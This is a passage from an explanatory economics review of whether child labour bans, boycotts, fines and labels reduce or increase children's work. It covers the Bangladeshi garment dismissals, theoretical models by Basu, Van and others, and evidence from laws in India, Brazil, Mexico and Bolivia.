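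Bourdillon and colleagues describe a related case in Sialkot, Pakistan, where families stitched footballs at home for export. After sensational press reports in 1996, foreign buyers insisted that children not do the stitching, and most of the work moved from homes to supervised factories. Pay and conditions for stitchers improved, but many women lost their income because they could not be away from home all day. Many of the children went into other factory work that was more hazardous and less flexible.

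The Sialkot children may have had more to lose than the garment workers of Dhaka. According to Bourdillon and colleagues, home stitching was not hazardous, many children combined it with school, and the income helped some of them attend. They say they give particular attention to the benefits of children's work because readers know less about them than about the harms. Their selection of cases reflects that aim, so it should not be taken as a fair sample of what happens when children lose their jobs.

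It is unusual for anyone to follow up on dismissed children. Bourdillon and colleagues write that when journalists exposed children making goods for Gap in 2007 and for the clothing chain Primark in 2008, attention again centred on getting the children out of work, and few people asked whether their lives improved.

### What tracing can establish

A tracing study finds dismissed workers again and records what they are doing, so its results leave out the children it fails to find. Suppose researchers look for 1,000 children, find 500, and learn that 250 of those are in worse work. The true share in worse work could be anywhere from 25 per cent, if none of the missing children are in worse work, to 75 per cent, if all of them are. The researchers can narrow that range only by finding more children or by making assumptions about the rest. Bellamy's account of Bangladesh does not say how many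 children were looked for, how many were found, or how many of those were in worse work.

The children missing from the study probably differ from those in it. Flower sellers and stone-crushers work in the open, where researchers can find them. It is much harder to find a maid in a locked flat, a girl in prostitution, a child who has returned to a village, or one hiding her age in another garment factory. Some of these children are far worse off than a flower seller and others are better off, so it is unclear whether the study overstated or understated the harm.

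Researchers also need to compare dismissed children with those who kept their jobs. That was feasible in Bangladesh, where thousands of children remained in the factories after the main wave of dismissals. Khair surveyed 507 girls in the industry, 33 parents or guardians and 62 employers to learn why the girls worked. A similar survey that included dismissed girls could have compared the two groups' pay, health and schooling.

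Factories used size to decide which children to dismiss, so those dismissed were probably more often malnourished than their taller workmates and might have fared worse even if they had kept their jobs. Part of any gap between the two groups would therefore reflect earlier poverty and hunger. Researchers would have needed to record height, age and family income before the dismissals, or at least to compare children of similar size and background.

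The follow-up visits also took place within a few years of the dismissals, too soon to show whether a boy in a welding shop later earned a skilled man's wage or a girl who married at 14 ever went back to work. The visits show that some children went into more dangerous jobs, and Arif's case shows how quickly a factory child could end up working on the street, but this evidence is not enough to conclude that most of the dismissed children ended up in such work.

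## How a lower wage can make children work more

The third step of the backfire argument is that poor families rely more on child work after they lose a child's wage. A family that needs a fixed sum of money has to sell more labour when each day's work earns less. This differs from the usual pattern, in which people sell less of something when its price falls.

Suppose a household needs 100 a week for food, rent and other basics (its subsistence income), but the adults earn only 70. A child who can earn 10 a day works 3 days a week to make up the missing 30. If her pay falls to 6 a day, she has to work 5 days to earn the same amount. If the adults' earnings rise to 100, she stops working.

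A child can make up for lower pay only up to a point. At 4 a day, a child who works six days earns only 24, and a brother or sister may have to start work as well. Many garment workers in Bangladesh had already reached that point. Sabeena, the 13-year-old machine operator whom Alam met, worked seven days a week, so she could not have worked more days in a worse-paid job. For families like hers, the third step depends mainly on whether other children went to work.

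### Why parents send children to work

The standard theory comes from Basu and Van's *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998). Its first premise, the luxury axiom, is that a family sends its children to work only if its income from sources other than child labour is very low. A child's free time is a luxury in the sense that poor families give up the child's earnings as soon as they can afford to. Basu and Van reject the popular view that child labour comes from selfish parents.

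Basu and Van point out that even in very poor countries, the children of families who are not poor seldom work. They also cite the historian Claudia Goldin, who found that in late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, children were less likely to work the more their fathers earned, and both boys and girls went out to work when their fathers were unemployed.

The second premise, the substitution axiom, is that adults can do the work that children do, which was true of most of the children's jobs in the Bangladeshi factories. An employer then compares what each costs for the same output, so if a child gets half as much done as an adult, the employer will hire the child only at half the adult's wage or less.

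### Two equilibria and a complete ban

The two axioms together allow the same economy to settle in either of two states. Suppose there are 1,000 families, each with one adult and one child, and a child does half as much work as an adult. Employers can hire 1,000 adults' worth of labour if only the adults work, and 1,500 if the children work too. Each extra worker adds less to output than the one before, so wages are lower when more people work. Say that an adult earns 110 a week when only adults work. When everyone works, an adult earns 70 and a child earns 35.

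Either state can last. When adults earn 110, no parent needs a child's wage, so the children stay at home, which keeps labour scarce and wages high. When adults earn 70, every family needs more money, so all the children work, which keeps wages down. If one family withdrew its child from work, the wage would hardly change, and the family would have to live on 70.

A complete ban takes all the children out of work at once. The adult wage rises to 110, and parents no longer want to send their children to work. If the government then repealed the ban, the children would not go back. Family income also rises slightly, from 105 to 110. Basu and Van call this a benign intervention because the law no longer constrains anyone once the adult wage has risen.

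In a less productive economy, there may be only one equilibrium. Suppose adults would earn only 90 even if no children worked. A ban would then cut the family's income from 105 to 90, giving parents a strong reason to evade it. Basu and Van think this is likely in very poor countries. A ban can still help there if it raises adult wages enough. Suppose adults had earned 60 and children 30, and the ban raised the adult wage to 95. Families would gain 5 and the children would stop working, but the government would have to keep enforcing the law.

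Basu and Van's model also relies on a third premise, which they did not list, that all profits go to a separate class of owners or to foreigners. Swinnerton and Rogers (1999), in *The Economics of Child Labor: Comment*, show that this premise matters. In the example with two equilibria, each of the first 1,000 units of labour adds at least 110 to output but costs only 70 when everyone works, so profits are at least 40 per family. If all families shared these profits equally, each would have at least 110 without the child's wage, and the low-wage equilibrium could not exist. When child labour persists in an economy that could afford to do without it, the problem is therefore one of distribution, and redistributing wealth could end it without a ban.

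### A ban that covers only some employers

Only a country's own government can ban child labour throughout its economy. Doepke and Zilibotti argue in *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?* that foreign boycotts can weaken domestic support for such a ban. The Harkin Bill would have affected only exporters. Basu and Van analyse this kind of partial ban by assuming that the government can enforce the law on some firms but not on others that are otherwise identical.

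If few firms are covered, wages and the number of working children do not change, because the covered firms hire adults and children take the jobs those adults left. With one child per family who does half an adult's work, this holds as long as the covered firms account for no more than two thirds of employment. Beyond that, there are not enough adults to fill the covered firms' jobs, so adult wages rise and children's wages fall. All the children may keep working for less money, and their families gain only if the adults' raise is larger than the children's loss.

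The garment factories employed only a tiny share of Bangladesh's working children, so the model predicts that workers would swap jobs without harm. Yet Basu and Van cite the Bangladeshi dismissals as a warning, quoting a 1995 newspaper commentary according to which "the children" went to much worse jobs. Their model cannot produce that outcome, because it treats jobs covered by the ban and other jobs as equally good. A child is worse off after a small partial ban only if export work was better paid or safer than the alternatives, which is an empirical question the theory leaves open.

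### Boycotts and fines that lower a child's pay

Basu and Zarghamee (2009), in *Is product boycott a good idea for controlling child labor?*, go further and argue that a boycott can increase child labour. They model a boycott as a discount, where shoppers will still buy a carpet made with child labour, but only at a lower price than one made by adults. A firm that hires even one child has to sell everything at the lower price, so firms divide into those that hire only adults and those that hire only children. Competition then passes the discount on to the children as lower wages. In the simplest version of the model, a 40 per cent discount cuts a child's pay by 40 per cent, from 10 a day to 6, and the child in the household example works 5 days instead of 3.

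Let *s* be the household's subsistence income, *a* what the adults earn and *c* a child's daily pay. The family needs (*s* − *a*)/*c* days of child work. A boycott lowers *c*, so the number of days rises as long as the adults earn less than *s* and the children have time to work more.

The effect reverses if the boycott is severe enough. Work is tiring, and if the wage falls low enough, parents will decide that it is not worth the child's effort. Child labour therefore rises as the boycott gets stronger, levels off when every child is working full time, and finally drops. Basu and Zarghamee warn that this drop may not be good for the children. In the example, the family would be left with 70 a week, and would be better off only if the boycott also moved the economy to an equilibrium with higher adult wages.

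A fine can work in the same way. Basu (2004), in *Child labor and the law*, shows that fining firms for employing children can increase child labour, but that a large enough fine reduces it. Suppose an employer expects inspectors to catch him on one day in a hundred. A fine of 400 then costs him 4 a day on average, so he will pay a child 6 instead of 10. A fine of 1,000 costs him 10 a day, and he will not hire the child at any wage.

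The Bangladeshi fine was probably too small to do either. By Alam's figures, employing a child saved a factory 430 taka a month in wages, and the maximum fine was 1,000 taka. Even if the courts had applied the fine separately to each child, a factory would have had to pay it about five times a year per child to lose the whole saving.

### Families that are not at subsistence

These results depend on families working towards a target income. A family that could manage without the child's wage may respond to lower pay by sending the child to work less. The model in Di Maio and Fabbri's *Consumer boycott, household heterogeneity, and child labor* (2012) allows for both responses, because parents weigh extra income against a child's free time even when the family is above subsistence.

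With their formula, a subsistence income of 100 and a six-day week, two families respond to the same pay cut in opposite directions:

| Adult earnings | Child's work at 10 a day | Child's work at 6 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70 a week | 4.5 days | 5.5 days |
| 110 a week | 2.5 days | about 2.2 days |

The poorer family still sends its child to work more days, but the increase is smaller than under a strict income target, where the same pay cut raises the days of work by two thirds.

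The most direct evidence comes from rural Pakistan. Bhalotra (2003), in *Is Child Work Necessary?*, reasoned that if children work to meet subsistence needs, they should work more when their wage is lower. She found this for boys, but found no statistically detectable effect of the wage for girls. The University of Bristol's *Child labour*, a summary of her research, suggests that girls work even when their families could do without the money, perhaps because parents favour boys or expect girls to gain less from school. The theory therefore has the least support for girls, who made up most of the dismissed garment workers in Bangladesh, although findings from rural Pakistan may not hold in Dhaka.

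Farm families are another exception. Bhalotra and Heady found in surveys from rural Ghana and Pakistan that children in families with more land were more likely to work. Where it is hard to hire labourers or sell land, a large farm makes a child's help more valuable, and this can outweigh the effect of the family's higher income. After Bhalotra and Heady accounted for income and family make-up, the pattern remained only for girls.

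A broader review, *From climatic to international shocks* (Ravetti, Bozzola and Bruederle, 2024), supports half of the luxury axiom. It covers studies of how child work changed after events such as droughts, crop failures, illness in the family and price changes. Of 31 events that made families poorer, 26 increased child work, 3 had no effect and 2 reduced it. But of 24 that made families better off, 9 reduced child work, 2 had no effect and 13 increased it, as good times often bring more work for children to do.

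The studies define child work in different ways, so the counts are only a rough guide. They are also weaker evidence about boycotts than they may seem, because a parent's illness makes the family poorer without reducing what a child can earn. A boycott makes the family poorer by cutting the child's own pay, which gives the child a reason to work less as well as a reason to work more.

### Adult wages

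The next objection is that adults may earn more when children leave. In the household example, the child works 5 days when her pay falls to 6 and the adults still earn 70. If the adults' earnings rise to 82, she needs to earn only 18, so she works 3 days, as she did before the boycott. A larger raise would reduce her work below 3 days.

Some evidence suggests that employers replace child workers with adults. Doran (2013), in *How Does Child Labor Affect the Demand for Adult Labor?*, used a schooling experiment in Mexico that reduced children's farm work. Demand for adult workers rose, and Doran ruled out the programme's payments as the cause. This supports the substitution axiom, at least on farms.

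Di Maio and Fabbri show how a boycott could raise adult wages. The boycott makes firms that employ children less profitable, so investors move their capital to firms that employ adults. With more equipment per worker, adults produce more and earn more. The boycott then reduces child work even in some families below subsistence. Suppose the average adult earns exactly the subsistence income of 100, a child earns 60 for a full week, and wages make up half the value of output. By their formula, a small boycott then reduces child work in families where adults earn more than about 86 and increases it in poorer families.

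They find that a boycott is more likely to reduce child labour under these conditions:

- Many families are close to the subsistence level, or above it.
- The country has a lot of capital per worker, and wages make up a small share of output.
- Investors cannot easily move their capital abroad.

If capital can leave freely, adult wages do not rise at all, and every family below subsistence has its children work more. Total child labour may still fall if enough families are above subsistence. Either way, better-off families gain and the poorest lose income.

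Basu and Zarghamee doubt that adult wages would move much in practice. Carpet weavers in Pakistan can also work in other trades, so a little more demand for adult weavers will hardly affect wages across the country. They admit that this is an empirical question, but Di Maio and Fabbri's model gives some reason to share their doubt. It assumes that every firm in the economy makes the boycotted product, whereas garment factories employed only a small part of Bangladesh's workforce and could lose their buyers to other countries. The rise in adult wages was therefore probably small.

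Adult wages could also fall. Michalak and Naqvi (2019), in *Child Labor*, note that if a boycott reduces the demand for labour in the exporting country, lower adult wages may push more families to send their children to work. In the household example, cutting the adults' earnings from 70 to 60 means the child works 4 days instead of 3, even if her own pay stays at 10. This risk was greatest if Bangladesh lost all its American orders.

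Most of these models also assume that employers compete for workers, which is why children bear the cost of a boycott or fine. In *‘Made in Dignity’*, Baland, Duprez and colleagues (2026) instead assume that exporters have enough market power to underpay producers. An employer who is underpaying a child could absorb part of a fine or discount out of his profit, so her pay would fall by less than the competitive models predict.

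### Children who cannot find more work

A family may want to sell five days of a child's labour and find no buyer. Basu and Zarghamee's simplest model excludes this possibility by assuming that firms will hire any amount of labour at the going wage. They say the result also holds when each extra worker adds less to output, but even then children can find work if they accept a low enough wage.

The garment factories dismissed children rather than cutting their pay and letting them work longer. Suppose the child in the example loses her three days of work at 10 a day and finds only two days at 6. She works less, but her family's income falls from 100 to 82, which puts it below subsistence. A researcher who counted only hours of work would record this as a success.

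The models also assume that adults always work, but Bellamy reports that several mothers gave up their jobs to look after dismissed children. If a mother earned 30 of the adults' 70, the family is left with 40 when she and her child both stop work. Some mothers may have relied on the factory to watch their children during the day, and so been unable to let them take jobs where nobody would watch them.

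### Labels

In *Are labels effective against child labor?*, Baland and Duprez (2009) find that a label's effect depends on how many producers can get it. They consider a poor country that sells the same product at home and abroad, and assume that only foreign buyers care whether children made it.

If enough adults can get the label to meet all foreign demand, they move into export production and children replace them in production for the home market. The labelled product cannot sell for more than the unlabelled one, because a higher price would draw more adults into labelled production until the difference disappeared. Wages change only if the label leads foreigners to buy more or less of the product overall. Since most child labour in every region serves the domestic economy, there are usually plenty of adult jobs in production for the home market that children can take over. A label that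 is easy to get may therefore reassure shoppers without reducing child labour.

If only a few producers can get the label, labelled goods sell for a higher price. Labelled producers generally gain, but the others may lose because foreign buyers pay less for unlabelled goods. In a version of the same analysis in *Three essays on the economics of aid*, Duprez (2009) shows that foreign consumers benefit if and only if the unlabelled producers are worse off. In his worked example, children in labelled families work less, while those in unlabelled families work as much as before for lower pay. Total child labour falls, but if producers get the label at random and their chance of getting it is small enough, the average family in the poor country is worse off.

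Duprez assumes that the label costs nothing, that inspectors never make mistakes and that adults can easily replace children. He chose these assumptions to favour labels, so a real scheme with fees and imperfect inspections is likely to do less good.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

The models make different predictions about wages as well as about children's work:

| Case | Children's pay | Adults' pay | Children's work |
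|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban with two equilibria (Basu and Van) | None | Rises to subsistence or above | Stops, and does not resume if the ban ends |
| Ban on a small share of employers (Basu and Van) | No change | No change | Moves to other firms; same total |
| Moderate boycott (Basu and Zarghamee) | Falls | Little or no change | Rises in families below subsistence |
| Boycott with capital that stays in the country (Di Maio and Fabbri) | Falls | Rises | Rises in the poorest families, falls in the others |
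| Label that most adults can get (Baland and Duprez) | Changes only if foreign demand does | Changes only if foreign demand does | Moves to the home market |
| Dismissed children find no other work | None | No change | Falls |

A fall in the total amount of child work could result from a successful ban, from a boycott that raised adult wages, or from children losing their jobs and finding no others. Family income helps distinguish these explanations, since it rises in the first case and falls in the last. If families aim strictly for a fixed income, they instead keep their spending steady by having their children work more, and the Cato Institute reports that household spending in India did stay the same after a ban in 1986.

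Researchers would also need to group families by the adults' earnings beforehand. If lower pay makes children work more in the poorest families and less in the others, an average across all families could show no effect. They would need to record the work of every child in the household, because a younger sister who never worked in a factory may be the one working the extra days.

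## What bans and trade have done to child labour, as measured

Economists have used household surveys to measure how child work changed after several countries changed their child labour laws. These were domestic laws, not foreign boycotts, but they offer the best available test of whether a ban on child labour can make families rely on it more. A study of India finds that it did, while studies of Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia find that child work fell or did not clearly change.

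### India's 1986 law

India's Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from a list of jobs that included mining, construction, loom weaving, garment production and making matches. Only 8 to 10 per cent of working children had jobs on the list. The law largely exempted farming, and parents could still employ their own children in a family business. Employers who broke the law faced three months to a year in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, or both.

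Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2015), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, compared a national survey from 1983 with surveys from 1987–88 and 1993–94. Child work fell throughout this period, but less among children aged 10 to 13, whom the law covered, than among those aged 14 to 17. Relative to the older group, the share of younger children who worked rose by 2.6 percentage points, or 22 per cent of its earlier level.

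This comparison is weak because older children started from a higher rate of work, so the same proportional fall would lower their rate by more percentage points. If rising incomes cut child work by a quarter at every age, a rate of 12 per cent would fall by 3 points and a rate of 32 per cent by 8 points. The law would then seem to have raised younger children's work by 5 points even if it had no effect. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared only 13- and 14-year-olds, who are more alike, the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

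Their main test therefore compares children of the same age. For example, one 11-year-old girl may have a brother of 12 and another a brother of 15. The law treats the girls alike, but of the brothers, only the 12-year-old is under the legal working age. If his pay falls, his sister may have to start work to replace the lost income. The researchers compared children who had a brother or sister aged 10 to 13 with children whose siblings were all of other ages, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed after 1986.

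After the law, having a sibling aged 10 to 13 raised the chance that a child aged 10 to 13 worked by 0.9 percentage points, or about 8 per cent of the earlier rate. For children aged 6 to 9, the rise was 0.4 points, a quarter of a very low earlier rate. These averages include many families in which no child under 14 had ever worked. Before the law, 15.3 per cent of 6- to 9-year-olds with a sibling aged 10 to 13 lived with a working sibling under 14, compared with 1.1 per cent of other 6- to 9-year-olds. If the whole increase came from families with a working child under 14, the rise among 6- to 9-year-olds in those families was about 3 points.

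Two checks support the link to the law. Having a sibling aged 14 to 17, whom the law did not cover, made no difference to a child's chance of working. The gap between the groups also did not widen from 1987–88 to 1993–94, when the law was already in force.

Children's wages fell by 7.8 per cent relative to adults' wages, which fits the theory that small fines lower children's pay and make poor families send more children to work. But only about 4 per cent of the people aged 10 to 17 in the sample had a recorded wage, and the survey recorded no wages for children who worked on family farms or in family businesses. Most of the extra work by siblings was of this kind, so nobody knows how much it added to the family's income.

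Authorities enforced the law, but weakly. Newspapers reported arrests in the bangle-making town of Firozabad in January 1987, which suggests employers knew about the law early on. In 1994 the *Times of India* reported that a false certificate of age cost 100 rupees. Between 2002 and 2008, the earliest years for which Bharadwaj and colleagues give the full sequence, inspectors found about 163,000 violations and the courts convicted in about 8,700 cases, roughly one conviction for every nineteen violations.

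The sibling effect appeared only in states with more inspections relative to the number of children in the listed jobs, and in states where more families depended on the listed industries. The theory predicts this pattern if inspections make children more expensive to hire but don't stop employers from hiring them altogether. But the inspection figures date from 1997 to 2005, so the researchers assumed that the states with the most inspections in those years also had the most a decade earlier. The differences between states were also only marginally significant.

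Bharadwaj and colleagues' estimates of the law's effects changed between versions of their study. In an early summary on the economics site VoxEU, they reported that work among children under 14 rose by 1.7 percentage points and that these children's wages fell by nearly 4 per cent. In an early abstract, they wrote that households were worse off in spending, food and assets. They found only very small declines in assets and diet quality in the 2015 draft, and no economically meaningful change in assets or calorie intake in the version published in 2020. In the published version they still found more child work and lower child wages, along with a fall in schooling among younger children. The published results therefore do not support the claim that the law made Indian families poorer.

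The study has only one survey from before the law, so it cannot show directly that the groups were following parallel trends before then. It also does not measure hours well, and would miss an increase from three days of work a week to five if work was already a child's main activity.

### Brazil's higher minimum age

In December 1998 Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16. The change applied only to children who turned 14 after it took effect, so researchers can compare those who turned 14 just before that date with those who turned 14 just after. The two groups are almost the same age and differ mainly in whether the law let them work.

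Bargain and Boutin (2021), in *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor*, found no clear effect of Brazil's minimum-age law on children as a whole. Their estimates make a very large effect unlikely, but are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points in the share of children working to a rise of about 3. About 20 per cent of Brazilian 14-year-olds worked in 1998, so the law could have cut child work by nearly a third or raised it by about a seventh.

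Piza, Souza and colleagues (2022), in *The Short- And Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban*, also found no overall effect. But paid work among urban boys fell by 35 per cent, mostly because fewer worked informally, and the share who only attended school rose by 10 per cent. The researchers found no short-term effect on girls or rural children.

The two teams disagree about whom to count. Bargain and Boutin included unpaid work and left out children who were not the sons or daughters of the household head. Piza and colleagues argue that the law could hardly affect unpaid work, since nearly all children who did it worked for their own household. About 80 per cent of working 14-year-olds in rural areas were unpaid. In towns, more than half of the girls with paid jobs were domestic servants, usually in an employer's home that no inspector would enter. Urban boys were more likely to work in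 factories and offices.

That is a sensible reason to look at urban boys separately, but doing so makes the result less reliable, because a single group can show a large change by chance and the sample is small. One of the comparisons covers only children born within ten weeks of the cut-off. If 14-year-olds make up about 2 per cent of the survey's roughly 380,000 people, that comparison includes about a thousand urban boys.

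The fall is more credible because Bargain and Boutin found signs that child work declined in regions with more labour inspections. In an earlier version of their paper, they found a significant drop among children in visible jobs in those regions. They found no general move into less visible work in that version, and no sign that other family members took over the children's jobs.

Few Brazilian families depended on their children's wages. In households with a 14-year-old, people under 18 earned about 5 per cent of total income on average, and they earned more than 20 per cent in only a tenth of these households. Most families could lose that money without sending another child to work.

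At 18, the boys were still almost 20 per cent less likely to have a paid job, although they had been free to work since they were 16. Piza and colleagues could detect no difference in their education, employment or wages between the ages of 22 and 29. The ban seems to have delayed the boys' start in work without clearly helping or harming their later careers.

### Mexico with and without penalties

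In June 2014, Mexico raised the minimum working age in its constitution from 14 to 15, with no new penalties. A labour law reform in June 2015 made employing a child under 15 punishable by one to four years in prison, a fine of 250 to 5,000 times the minimum wage, or both. The reform also restricted the hours and jobs of workers aged 15 to 17 and barred employers from hiring those who had not finished basic schooling, so employers could not simply replace a 14-year-old with a slightly older child.

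Kozhaya and Martínez Flores (2025), in *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance*, used a survey of about 126,000 households per quarter. To study the 2015 reform, they compared children born in 2000 who were still 14 when it took effect with those who had already turned 15. The reform cut the younger group's chance of working by 1.2 percentage points, or 16 per cent, and raised their school enrolment by 2.2 points. The same comparison for the 2014 amendment showed no effect on work and a small rise in schooling. As a check, they also tested a made-up reform in 2013 and found no effect on work or schooling.

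The fall came from paid jobs in manufacturing and services, and mainly from towns and low-income households. The subsistence theory predicts that low-income households would send more children to work. Parents and older siblings did not work more to make up for the lost wages. But the survey records work only for people aged 12 and over, so it could not show whether siblings under 12 had started to work. The Indian study found part of its effect among younger siblings.

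Timing may explain why the reform had a lasting effect even though it kept nobody in the study out of work for much more than six months. Children born in 2000 normally finished lower secondary school in the summer of 2015, just as the reform took effect. A 14-year-old who could not take a job that summer had more reason to enrol for another year. A ban may matter less at an age when children are not deciding whether to leave school.

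The contrast between the two years suggests that penalties matter, but other things changed too. News coverage stressed schooling in 2014 and prison and fines in 2015, and the government stepped up inspections. Inspectors made about 245,000 visits in the two years after the reform and found children under 15 at work in 7,748 cases. Kozhaya and Martínez Flores acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the penalties, the news coverage and the inspections.

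### Bolivia's legalisation of younger children's work

In 2014 Bolivia went against ILO recommendations by letting children work for themselves from age 10 and for other people from 12, with permission from their parents and the local authorities. The official minimum age stayed at 14. Working children aged 12 and 13 gained the right to the adult minimum wage, and employers had to give them two paid hours a day for study. The government reversed the main provisions for children under 14 in 2018.

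Lakdawala, Martínez Heredia and Vera-Cossio (2023), in *The Impact of Expanding Worker Rights to Informal Workers*, found that fewer children worked once it was legal. They compared 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, whose right to work had not changed, in annual household surveys from 2012 to 2019. While the law was in force, 13-year-olds' chance of working fell by nearly 4 percentage points relative to that of 14-year-olds. They put this at 16 per cent of the earlier rate in the 2023 paper, but at about 22 per cent in *Reducing child labour* (2025), their VoxDev summary of the published study. The effect faded after the law was reversed.

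The proposed explanation is that employers wanted to avoid attention. The law made the labour ministry responsible for inspecting child labour, and inspections more than doubled. There were still only about 300 a year nationwide, so most employers never saw an inspector. But most of them ran unregistered businesses, and a visit about a child could expose whatever else they were hiding. Child work fell most near the ministry's offices and at fixed workplaces, and did not change in homes or among street sellers. The children did not move into prohibited jobs.

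The new protections did little for the children who kept working. Before the law, more than 65 per cent of child workers did hazardous jobs and over a third reported an injury. The researchers found no improvement in safety afterwards.

This comparison shares a weakness with the Mexican one. It would exaggerate the fall in child work if employers replaced 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds. Lakdawala and colleagues found no substantial effects around ages 10 and 12, where the law had also changed the rules, perhaps because few children that young were working.

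### Minimum ages that exist only on paper

Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia put some effort into enforcing minimum-age laws, but many poorer countries do not. Edmonds and Shrestha (2012), in *The impact of minimum age of employment regulation on child labor*, looked for effects of these laws in surveys from 59 mostly low-income countries. If employers obeyed such a law, few children just under the minimum age would have paid jobs, and many more would have them just after reaching it.

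Edmonds and Shrestha found no evidence that any country they examined enforced its minimum age for work, although one seemed to enforce its rules on light work. A child's age explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who had paid work, while characteristics shared by all children in a household, which would include its income and location, explained 63 per cent.

This method would miss a law that affected children of all ages equally, or one that led families to send a much younger sibling to work. But it shows that most of these laws were not keeping under-age children out of paid jobs. In a later review, *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?*, Edmonds (2014) concluded that minimum ages are not a useful way to promote education. The newer Mexican results suggest that they can be, at least where the law has penalties and there are school places.

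| Law and study | Children compared | Effect on child work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| India 1986 (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Same age, with or without a sibling aged 10–13 | +0.9 points at ages 10–13; +0.4 at ages 6–9 | One survey before the law |
| Brazil 1998 (Bargain and Boutin) | Turned 14 just before or after the change | Between about −6 and +3 points | Too imprecise to rule out moderate effects |
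| Brazil 1998 (Piza and colleagues) | The same, urban boys only | Paid work −35% | Small sample of one group |
| Mexico 2014 (Kozhaya and Martínez Flores) | Aged 14 or 15 at the change | No clear effect | No data on work by children under 12 |
| Mexico 2015 (Kozhaya and Martínez Flores) | Aged 14 or 15 at the change | −1.2 points | Penalties, publicity and inspections came together |
| Bolivia 2014 (Lakdawala and colleagues) | Aged 13 or 14 | Nearly −4 points | Employers may have swapped younger children for older ones |
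| Minimum ages in 59 countries (Edmonds and Shrestha) | Below or above the legal age | No sign of enforcement | Misses effects that do not depend on the child's age |

### Trade agreements and export prices

The evidence most relevant to the Harkin Bill comes from trade agreements, because they tie a country's access to foreign markets to its labour rules. Miravet and Martinez (2026) report that more than 60 per cent of the trade agreements signed since 2010 cover labour issues, but they consider the effect of these provisions unclear.

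Abman, Lundberg and colleagues (2023), in *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements*, used household surveys from 101 developing countries to study child labour clauses. They found that agreements without a ban on child labour reduced child employment and raised school enrolment, especially at ages 14 to 17. Bans in the agreements raised employment at ages 14 to 17 and lowered enrolment among both younger and older children.

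This is the strongest statistical support for the backfire argument in a trade setting, but some of the extra work may not be child labour, since work at ages 15 to 17 counts only if it is hazardous. The fall in enrolment is harder to dismiss, particularly among younger children. Abman and colleagues also report that income inequality between households appears to have narrowed because children earned more, so some poor families may have gained money while their children lost schooling.

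Governments also choose which agreements to sign, so countries that accept a child labour clause may differ from those that do not, both in their trading partners and in their own policies. Abman and colleagues use methods meant to account for these differences, but they cannot assign clauses to countries at random. A clause also usually commits a government to act, whereas the Harkin Bill would have stopped goods at the border.

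Their finding that trade agreements without such bans reduce child work fits earlier research on Vietnam by Eric Edmonds and Nina Pavcnik. When Vietnam opened up its rice exports in the 1990s, the domestic price of rice rose. In *The Effect of Trade Liberalization on Child Labor* (2005), they found that child labour declined more where the price rose more, and that higher prices could account for almost half of the national decline. A higher price makes a child's help on a rice farm more valuable, but it also makes the family richer and so less reliant on the child's work. In Vietnam the second effect was stronger.

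Vietnam's experience may not hold for other goods or places. In the review of economic shocks by Ravetti and colleagues, more than half of the events that made families better off increased child work. Edmonds and Pavcnik compared countries and found that those that trade more have less child labour, mostly because they have higher incomes. If exports reduce child labour by raising family incomes, a boycott that cuts exports could increase it even among families whose children never worked in the export industry.

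### Why the results differ

Heavier inspection was associated with more child work in India but less in Brazil and Bolivia. Differences in the risk to employers may explain this. In theory, employers who expect a small fine keep employing children but pay them less, while those who expect a large fine stop employing them. Indian employers could buy a false certificate and were rarely convicted, so many may have kept the children and paid them less. In Bolivia, an employer with an unregistered business could avoid an inspection by no longer hiring 13-year-olds.

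The range of jobs a ban covers may also matter. India's age limit applied to a list of jobs that employed no more than a tenth of working children, and it still allowed children to work on farms and in family businesses. Mexico's reform applied across the economy, though it did not regulate or penalise work on subsistence farms. It also made slightly older children harder to hire.

Poverty probably explains part of the difference between these countries, but it cannot explain all of it. In India the effects were larger in poorer families, and in Brazil few families relied heavily on a child's pay. Yet in Mexico child work fell mainly in low-income households. Poor Mexican families had support that most Indian families in the 1980s lacked, including a large programme that paid parents whose children attended school. With so few countries to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference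 is due to poverty, penalties or coverage.

An unenforced ban probably changes little. A ban that makes children slightly more expensive to employ can increase child work where families live close to subsistence and their children can find other work. A ban that makes employers unwilling to hire children at all can reduce child work, at least where most families can manage without a child's wage.

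### Domestic bans as a guide to foreign pressure

A foreign buyer can punish a factory far more severely than an Indian magistrate could. Bangladeshi garment factories stood to lose their largest market, and they dismissed children rather than cutting their wages. In that respect Bangladesh resembles Bolivia more than India. But a dismissed child loses her whole wage until she finds other work, while the average Indian child's wage fell by less than a tenth. If families respond to lost income as the Indian study suggests, the pressure on siblings to work may have been much greater in Dhaka than in India.

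Foreign pressure can also put adults out of work, which a domestic ban usually does not. When Mexico barred 14-year-olds from factories, the factories kept their customers. If a boycott drives orders to another country, parents lose work too. None of the studies of domestic bans measures that loss.

National surveys could not have detected the effect of the Bangladeshi dismissals. If 50,000 children lost their jobs, they were less than 1 per cent of the country's working children, and even the Mexican study, with its very large sample, measured a much larger change, of 16 per cent. The surveys mostly record whether children work and seldom how dangerous the work is, so these studies are weaker evidence on whether dismissed children end up in worse jobs than on whether families rely more on child work.

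## How work moves from export factories to less visible places

The fourth step of the backfire argument is that pressure moves work from factories that foreign buyers inspect to places they don't inspect. People use this claim to describe three different events. Children may leave an export factory and take jobs that the standard does not cover, as some of the dismissed garment workers did. Production may move instead, when a factory sends part of an order to a small workshop or to families at home, where other children do the work. Or neither may move, because the children stay in the factory and managers hide them from visitors.

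Researchers need different kinds of evidence to find children who were dismissed, children who do factory work at home, and children whom managers hide from inspectors. Researchers who trace dismissed children would miss a girl who stitches a factory's orders at home and never worked in the factory. Inspectors who visit only the factory can miss both her and the hidden children.

### Measuring leakage

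The leakage rate is the increase a rule causes in an activity outside the covered sector, divided by the decrease inside it. Suppose a rule removes 1,000 children from export factories, and as a result 600 more children work elsewhere. The leakage rate is 60 per cent, and 400 fewer children work overall.

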